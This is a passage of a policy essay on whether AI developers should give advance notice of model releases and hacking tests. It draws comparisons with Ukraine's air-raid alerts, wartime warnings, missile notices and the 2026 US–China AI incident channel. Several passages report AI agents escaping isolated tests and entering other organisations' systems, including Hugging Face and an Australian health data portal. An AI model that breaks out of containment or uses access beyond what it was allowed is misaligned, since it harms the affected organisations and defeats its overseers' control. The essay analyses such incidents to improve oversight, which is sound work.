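The evidence that warnings to civilians can save lives is much better. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government helped two companies develop a phone app that sounds an alarm when an air attack threatens a region. Sirens and social media carried the same alerts.

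*Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) covers 3,256 of these alerts between March and September 2022. It uses anonymous location data from about 17 million mobile devices, roughly 60 per cent of those in the country. The data came from ordinary apps rather than the alert app, so they included people regardless of how they heard the warning.

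For each alert, the researchers measured how far devices moved each minute, from 10 minutes before the alert to 30 minutes after. Movement was steady before the alert and rose sharply after it, which is good evidence that people were reacting to the alert and not to something they had already seen or heard.

#### From movement to lives

Estimating casualties took more assumptions. In outline, the researchers:

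1. used the early months to estimate how much civilian casualties fell when people moved more after an alert;
2. imagined a Ukraine without alerts, in which people moved less;
3. converted the lost movement into extra casualties, allowing for changes in the number of alerts and the deadliness of attacks.

The paper estimates that there would have been 1,617 more civilian casualties if nobody had moved, and 1,269 more if people had taken as much shelter without alerts as they did in the last months of the study. Its headline range of 35 to 45 per cent comes from these two estimates.

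The 35 to 45 per cent range is a share of the roughly 3,600 casualties that occurred, not of those that would have occurred without alerts. Adding the avoided casualties gives a total of about 4,900 to 5,200, so the alerts prevented roughly 26 to 31 per cent of the casualties that would otherwise have occurred. The paper once describes the range as a share of "potential" casualties, which makes the effect sound larger than its figures imply.

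The estimate depends mostly on the link between movement and safety. Places where people moved more may also have had better shelters or lighter attacks, so some of the difference in casualties may have nothing to do with the alerts. The estimate also applies a relationship from the early months to later ones, and relies on casualty records that draw heavily on news reports. The evidence that alerts made people move is therefore stronger than the evidence for how many lives they saved, though it would be surprising if so much sheltering had saved nobody.

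#### Alert fatigue

People responded strongly in the first four months and much less from July to September. Van Dijcke and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **Did people learn to shelter underground nearby?** Phones record altitude, and fewer of them were going down after alerts later in the war.
- **Did they stay at home between two walls, as the government advised?** The response fell just as much among people who were already outside.
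- **Did they stop trusting alerts that proved false?** The response fell in areas with many false alarms and in areas with few.

People's response to alerts fell most where they had recently spent the longest time under alert. The researchers conclude that constant warnings wore people out. They estimate that between 8 and 15 per cent of the casualties in the later months could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

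People responded about 50 per cent more strongly on days when the government also sent out a special nationwide warning about Russian plans. These warnings went out around major public holidays, so something else about those days may explain part of the difference. People near the front line responded about twice as strongly as people 275 km farther away.

### The legal duty to warn

Ukraine's government issued its alerts to protect its own people, but the laws of war also require attackers to give warning. The Hague Regulations of 1907 require the commander of an attacking force to do everything possible to warn the authorities before a bombardment, except in an assault. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions is broader. Under Article 57, "effective advance warning shall be given of attacks which may affect the civilian population", unless circumstances do not permit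 it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross considers this duty binding on every state, including those that have not joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not joined, but both accept that attackers have a duty to warn.

The exception leaves room for argument. A commander loses little by warning people to stay away from a fixed target, such as a bridge, but one who wants to kill an enemy officer in an apartment can say that a warning would let the officer escape. Lawyers generally accept surprise as a reason not to warn, but they disagree about how often an attacker needs it.

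A warning doesn't turn civilians who stay into legitimate targets. The attacker still has to aim only at military targets, take precautions and call off an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians.

### Warnings from attackers

Some attackers' warnings have clearly given people a chance to escape. In November 2015, American aircraft dropped leaflets over oil trucks serving the Islamic State in eastern Syria, telling the drivers to run. About 45 minutes later, the aircraft destroyed 116 trucks. The drivers knew exactly what the target was and could get away from it on foot.

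Warnings about buildings have gone wrong more often. In Mosul in April 2016 the US military exploded a missile above a house where the Islamic State kept money, to make the people inside leave. They left, but a woman ran back in and died in the attack that followed. The Americans had borrowed the method from Israel, which calls it "roof knocking".

Israel has used warnings on a larger scale than any other recent attacker. It says it dropped about 2.5 million leaflets and made more than 165,000 phone calls in the Gaza war of 2008 and 2009. A UN fact-finding mission led by Richard Goldstone acknowledged these efforts but found that many of the warnings were not effective. It said a warning should reach the people in danger, give them time to react, tell them clearly what to do and be credible. Many leaflets didn't say where people could safely go, and the mission thought that firing at a roof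 as a warning was itself a form of attack. Israel rejected the mission's report as biased and argued that Hamas had put civilians at risk by fighting from among them.

A later UN inquiry into the 2014 war found that, in several cases it examined, families either hadn't understood that a small explosion on the roof was a warning or hadn't had enough time to leave. In one case, the family had a few minutes in the early morning, when many of them had been asleep. Israel maintained that its warnings went beyond what the law required and had saved many lives. Both accounts could be right, because investigators mostly examine attacks in which people died and so see few of the cases where families left in time.

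Warnings to whole areas raise a different problem, because people need somewhere safe to go and a safe way to get there. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel told residents of the south to leave. Human Rights Watch documented Israeli strikes that killed people as they fled, including 23 who had left the village of Marwahin after a warning. Israel said Hezbollah was moving fighters and rockets through the same area.

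On 13 October 2023 Israel told about 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to move south, initially giving them 24 hours. The UN said this was impossible without devastating humanitarian consequences. Israel said the order was meant to protect civilians and that Hamas was telling them to stay. Hundreds of thousands of people moved, which probably took many out of the heaviest early fighting. But Israeli strikes also killed people in the south, and critics argued that the order amounted to forced displacement.

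Counts of leaflets and calls show how much effort went into warning people, and investigations show where warnings failed, but neither measures how many lives a warning saved. Comparing warned attacks with similar unwarned ones would be a better test, but it is difficult because attackers choose when to warn. They are more likely to warn when the target can't move, when they have time and when they expect civilians nearby, and each of these affects the death toll. The attacker's records would help separate these effects from the effect of the warning, but armies rarely release them.

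## Where the comparison with conflict fails

Most writers who compare AI with missiles want to prevent a war that neither side intends. Shoker and colleagues contrast confidence-building measures, which deal with relations between states, with domestic AI rules, which deal with companies and their customers. Horowitz and Scharre's CNAS report is about military systems such as drones. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* suggests that China and the United States use confidence-building measures to make military crises involving AI less likely. A paper from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also cites Cold War hotlines and arms control in arguing for small, practical steps, though it describes AI governance as "different in many respects".

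In 2024 Ioana Puscas of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research warned that existing measures may be of limited use as templates because AI is complex and has uses in many fields. That year Puscas gave a group of governments a list of possible measures, which included talks between militaries, legal reviews of AI weapons and sharing good testing practice, but not advance notice of AI tests.

None of these writers focuses on a company telling its own government about a product launch. Anyone who uses the record of missile notices or air-raid alerts to argue about commercial releases applies it to a different problem.

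### A notice removes the danger of a misread missile test

When Russia tells the United States about a missile test, most of the danger goes away, because the danger was that someone would mistake the test for an attack. Telling CAISI that a new model is good at hacking does not reduce the model's ability to hack.

But some military notices do concern real danger. Warnings to ships and pilots keep them out of the area where a missile will fall, and air-raid alerts warn people that an attack may be coming. Notice of a dangerous model's release is more like these warnings than like a launch notice.

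People can also misread what an AI system does. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that an AI agent inside its infrastructure wasn't a deliberate attack. A government can also misread its own information. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China in spring 2026. Notice from abroad could not have prevented that mistake, though a phone call might have exposed it.

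AI therefore needs two kinds of notice. Notice meant to reassure a rival government can leave out the system's capabilities, but notice meant to help defenders prepare is of little use unless it describes them.

### Others can see a missile launch

A missile launch notice reassures the recipient because they can match it with a missile on their radar. Nobody outside an AI company can see a hacking test it runs on isolated computers, so the recipient of a notice can't check it against anything, and outsiders can't tell when the company has failed to give one.

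*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar problem that governments had with underground nuclear tests. In 1963 seismologists couldn't always tell a test from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed later that year didn't cover underground tests.

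The largest training runs are easier to see because they need thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Daley examines a possible agreement in which the United States and China would declare such runs in advance and data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify. But declaring a training run would not reveal any capabilities the model gains afterwards, for example when its developer lets it reason for longer before answering.

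A hacking test becomes visible to outsiders once it escapes. If OpenAI had warned Hugging Face beforehand, Hugging Face could have compared the notice with the intrusion, much as a radar operator compares a launch notice with a missile on the screen.

A hostile government could abuse advance notice by passing off a real attack as an escaped test, just as Russia used a military exercise as cover for its troops near Ukraine. A notice would be harder to abuse if it listed the internet addresses the test would use and named someone who could stop it. An attacker could put false details in the notice, but would be unlikely to stop the attack when the victim called.

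### A launch happens once

An intercontinental missile lands about half an hour after launch, whereas an AI model can be released in stages, as GPT-5.6 was, and updated afterward. Any of these stages or updates could make the model more dangerous, and companies and their critics may disagree about which one counts as the release, as they did over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Military exercises are a better comparison, because they also take time and happen in stages. Developers could also copy Russia's way of keeping observers out, by dividing an activity into parts that each fall below the threshold. If two firms in different countries each carried out $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations of a joint training run, both would be below a limit of $10^{26}$, although the whole run used $1.2 \times 10^{26}$.

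A rule could instead require notice before anyone outside the company first uses the model, a date that is fairly hard to disguise. This wouldn't cover internal use or later improvements. To cover improvements, the rule would also have to define when an updated model is different enough to need a new notice, which is much harder than defining first outside use.

### States exchange notices, but companies only send them

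Agreements between states depend on each side getting something back, as Russia's complaint about the Hague Code showed. A company that notifies a regulator gets no comparable information in return.

In principle, legal penalties should make a company's notice more reliable than a state's. The European Commission can fine a developer, whereas nobody could fine Russia for undercounting its troops. But the voluntary American scheme has neither legal penalties nor reciprocal notices.

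Even governments may not be equal enough for an exchange to suit both. Daley argues that a state will accept mutual warning only if it doesn't expect its lead to last. Suppose a warning that the rival has started a major training run is worth $W$, and revealing its own run costs a state $C$. If $q$ is the probability that the rival will start the next important run first, notice is worthwhile for the state when

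$$qW > (1-q)C$$

If the two states are equally likely to be first, $q$ is 0.5 and declaring is worthwhile when the warning is worth more than the secret. For a state that is 90 per cent sure it will be first, the warning must be worth more than nine times as much as the secret. If American officials are confident of their lead, they therefore have little reason to declare training runs to China.

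Notice of an accident reveals much less about who is ahead, so a leader may find it easier to accept. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that President Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks, The Straits Times reported.

### The developer is both the danger and the source of the warning

An AI developer has a commercial reason to play down its model's risks, or sometimes to exaggerate its abilities, whereas Ukraine's government had no reason to play down a Russian air raid. In that respect, a developer's notice is more like an attacker's warning than like Ukraine's alerts.

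A developer resembles an attacker only to a limited extent, because it usually doesn't want anyone to get hurt. It also knows more about the model than outsiders do, so defenders would lose a lot by ignoring its notice. Government testers can make that notice more credible by checking it and publishing their findings, as CAISI and UK AISI did with Kimi K3.

A developer that warns of a dangerous model can also decide not to release it, whereas Ukrainian officials could only tell people that missiles were on the way.

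### Shelter takes minutes and software takes weeks

People in Ukraine began moving within minutes of an air-raid alert, but fixing software takes weeks, so notice of a release has to come much further ahead.

Some defences are quick, however. If an AI agent escapes from a test, a network operator can block the addresses it uses, change stolen passwords and disconnect a database. A few minutes' warning could help with all of these, so air-raid alerts are a reasonable model for a test that goes wrong.

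Air-raid alerts are a poor comparison for warnings about an open-weight release, because an air-raid alert ends. A hospital can disconnect a system for an afternoon, but not for the years in which people can run a downloaded model. Warnings to civilians often failed because people had no safe place to go. A hospital that hears about a dangerous model when no patch exists has a similar problem, though a much less desperate one.

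### Notice of a model can be worth money

Advance notice of a missile launch mostly contains things that other countries' sensors would detect anyway, whereas advance notice of a model can help a competitor plan its own release.

Military notices can reveal secrets too, which may be why China has no launch agreement with the United States. Daley compares missile silos, which inspectors can easily identify, with biotechnology plants, where a fermenter could be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An AI data centre is between the two. It is large and visible, but the same chips may serve commercial products, research and intelligence work, so checking a declaration could expose all three. Even very limited reports, collected over months, could show how often a laboratory runs experiments.

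Daley proposes letting the inspected side check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, although nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. A simpler step would be to send less information. Before a hacking test, a company could give the recipient only a digital fingerprint of its test plan, a short code computed from the document that reveals none of its contents. If an agent escaped, the company would hand over the plan, and the recipient could use the code to check that the company had written it before the test and had not changed it since.

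### Thousands of alerts and a handful of releases

The Ukraine study covered 3,256 alerts, while most of the evidence on AI notice in 2026 comes from six releases or delays. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so, all else equal, an estimate based on six cases would have about $\sqrt{3256/6} \approx 23$ times as much random error.

Researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing organisations instead of releases. Project Glasswing's first partners, for example, got Mythos Preview about eight weeks before the second group. If both groups used the same software, researchers could compare how soon each group installed the fix and how many attacks against each succeeded.

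The comparison wouldn't be fair now, because Anthropic chose the first partners, which included some of the world's richest technology companies. If a future scheme had more qualified applicants than places, officials could choose among them by lottery. The applicants who won places would then be similar on average to those who didn't, and a clear difference between the two groups would probably be due to early access.

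### What carries over

#### Reach the person who will act

Norway's warning never reached the Russian radar operators, and nobody who received OpenAI's June alert stopped the tests. An AI developer could ask for confirmation of receipt from the receiving agency's duty officer, not just from its general mailbox.

#### Define the duty narrowly

Agreements on missile launches have lasted longest when they covered a few clearly defined events. AI is difficult to define. Some delegates at the workshop Puscas held in 2024 raised this as an obstacle, but others pointed out that governments had agreed on confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon.

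Governments could do the same for AI by defining the event instead of the technology. The definition "an automated system ran commands on another organisation's computer without permission" is fairly easy to apply, whoever built the system and however it works, unlike "a serious AI incident".

A narrow definition can also go out of date. Critics of the reports that states exchange under the Biological Weapons Convention have complained that scientific advances could make the official forms outdated. A duty to give notice based on the size of a training run can go out of date in the same way, so a law or agreement should set a date for reviewing it.

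#### Save warnings for when they matter

Ukraine's alert fatigue suggests that too many warnings can wear people out even when they are accurate, and the open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports had a similar problem. An agency notified of every model update would probably begin to skim the notices. Developers could list routine updates monthly and send separate notices only for new dangerous abilities and tests that could reach other people's computers.

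#### A warning doesn't end the duty of care

An attacker that warns civilians still has its other duties to them, and it would be odd to expect less of a software company that gives advance notice. For example, a hospital that fails to install a patch within 30 days hasn't consented to being hacked.

A developer that has given notice should still isolate its tests, repair its safeguards and hold back a model that is too dangerous to release. Lawmakers could specify that notice is no defence if the developer was careless. Otherwise a company might send a notice mainly to protect itself in court.

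### Where the comparison fits best

The comparison works best when one government notifies another of a military test that the other might mistake for an attack, such as sending a group of autonomous boats into disputed waters. Both sides can see the boats, both want to avoid a battle, and the exercise has a start and an end. CNAS (2026) argued in May that military AI was the most tractable subject for talks between the United States and China, because both have an interest in avoiding unintended escalation.

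Some existing rules cover part of this. A boat that endangers shipping is just as dangerous with or without a crew, so the usual notices of areas to avoid can apply either way. An AI notice could add that a machine will choose the boat's movements and describe how the boat will react if another ship comes close.

In their CNAS report, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a country could mark its autonomous vehicles with lights, flags or radio signals, or declare that the vehicles will fire only if fired on first. They warn that a signal that others believe but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

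Rules of war can collapse when following them is dangerous. Before the First World War, the rules on attacking merchant ships required submarines to surface, which exposed them to attack, and navies abandoned the rules during the war. Giving notice of an AI release or test requires much less of states, so they have less reason to break their word, at least in peacetime.

The R Street Institute wants Washington to talk to Beijing without signing anything. Its *AI Dialogue with China* cites the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleship tonnage. Japan left the treaty system in 1934, after the other signatories had spent years planning their navies around the limits. This precedent is a serious objection to limits on what a country may build, but a much weaker one to advance notice, which leaves each side free to build what it likes. A country that kept sending notices after its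 rival had stopped would still be giving away information, though.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No government has publicly agreed to notify another before running an AI test. The closest arrangement is a channel for AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed to create when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists the channel alongside a new China–US AI Dialogue, and reports that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

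On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the channel as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Sharing good practice could eventually make each country's notices easier for the other to interpret, but a country can share its test methods without saying when its next test will happen.

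Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be allowed to act autonomously in major military actions, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

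| Arrangement | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 | Advance notice of tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Humans keep control of decisions to use them | Agreed | No |
| AI Dialogue | Risks and benefits of AI, probably including testing practice | Agreed in September; leaders promised more cooperation in November | None announced |
| AI incident channel | Alerts about serious incidents | Agreed in September, with key terms not announced | No, it concerns incidents |
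| Military AI understanding | No autonomous AI in major military actions | Described by Bessent in November | No |
| Military memorandum | Crisis communication and prevention | Promised in September; a working group met in early November | None announced |

#### What the incident channel still needs

Neither government can pass on information it doesn't have. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. No American federal law specifically requires such reports. Lee and Hedlin add in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that China has extensive authority over its companies but divides AI oversight among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety. An American official calling with an urgent warning might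 therefore have trouble finding the right person in Beijing, and a Chinese official would have a similar problem in Washington.

The two sides also need to agree on what counts as an incident. Triolo thinks an AI agent getting into websites without permission would be a likely trigger. Chan expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If Chan's threshold had applied between the United States and Australia, OpenAI's agents could have entered an Australian government health data portal without anyone having to call, unless the intrusion caused serious harm.

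A channel can also close when governments need it most. The American and Chinese militaries have discussed safety at sea and in the air under a 1998 agreement, and they met again in Shanghai in November, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But the talks stopped for 20 months after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, UA.News reports in *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. An AI channel run by technical staff might be easier to keep open than talks between admirals. Triolo thinks it could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well both sides protected sensitive information.

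The Cold War record is somewhat encouraging. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. They later added centres for reducing nuclear risk and, in 2013, extended the centres' work to cyber incidents, according to War on the Rocks. President Barack Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

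The duty to give advance notice of missile launches was partial in 1971 and became broader in 1988. The AI incident channel could likewise expand to include notice of planned tests, but only if companies tell their governments about the tests first.
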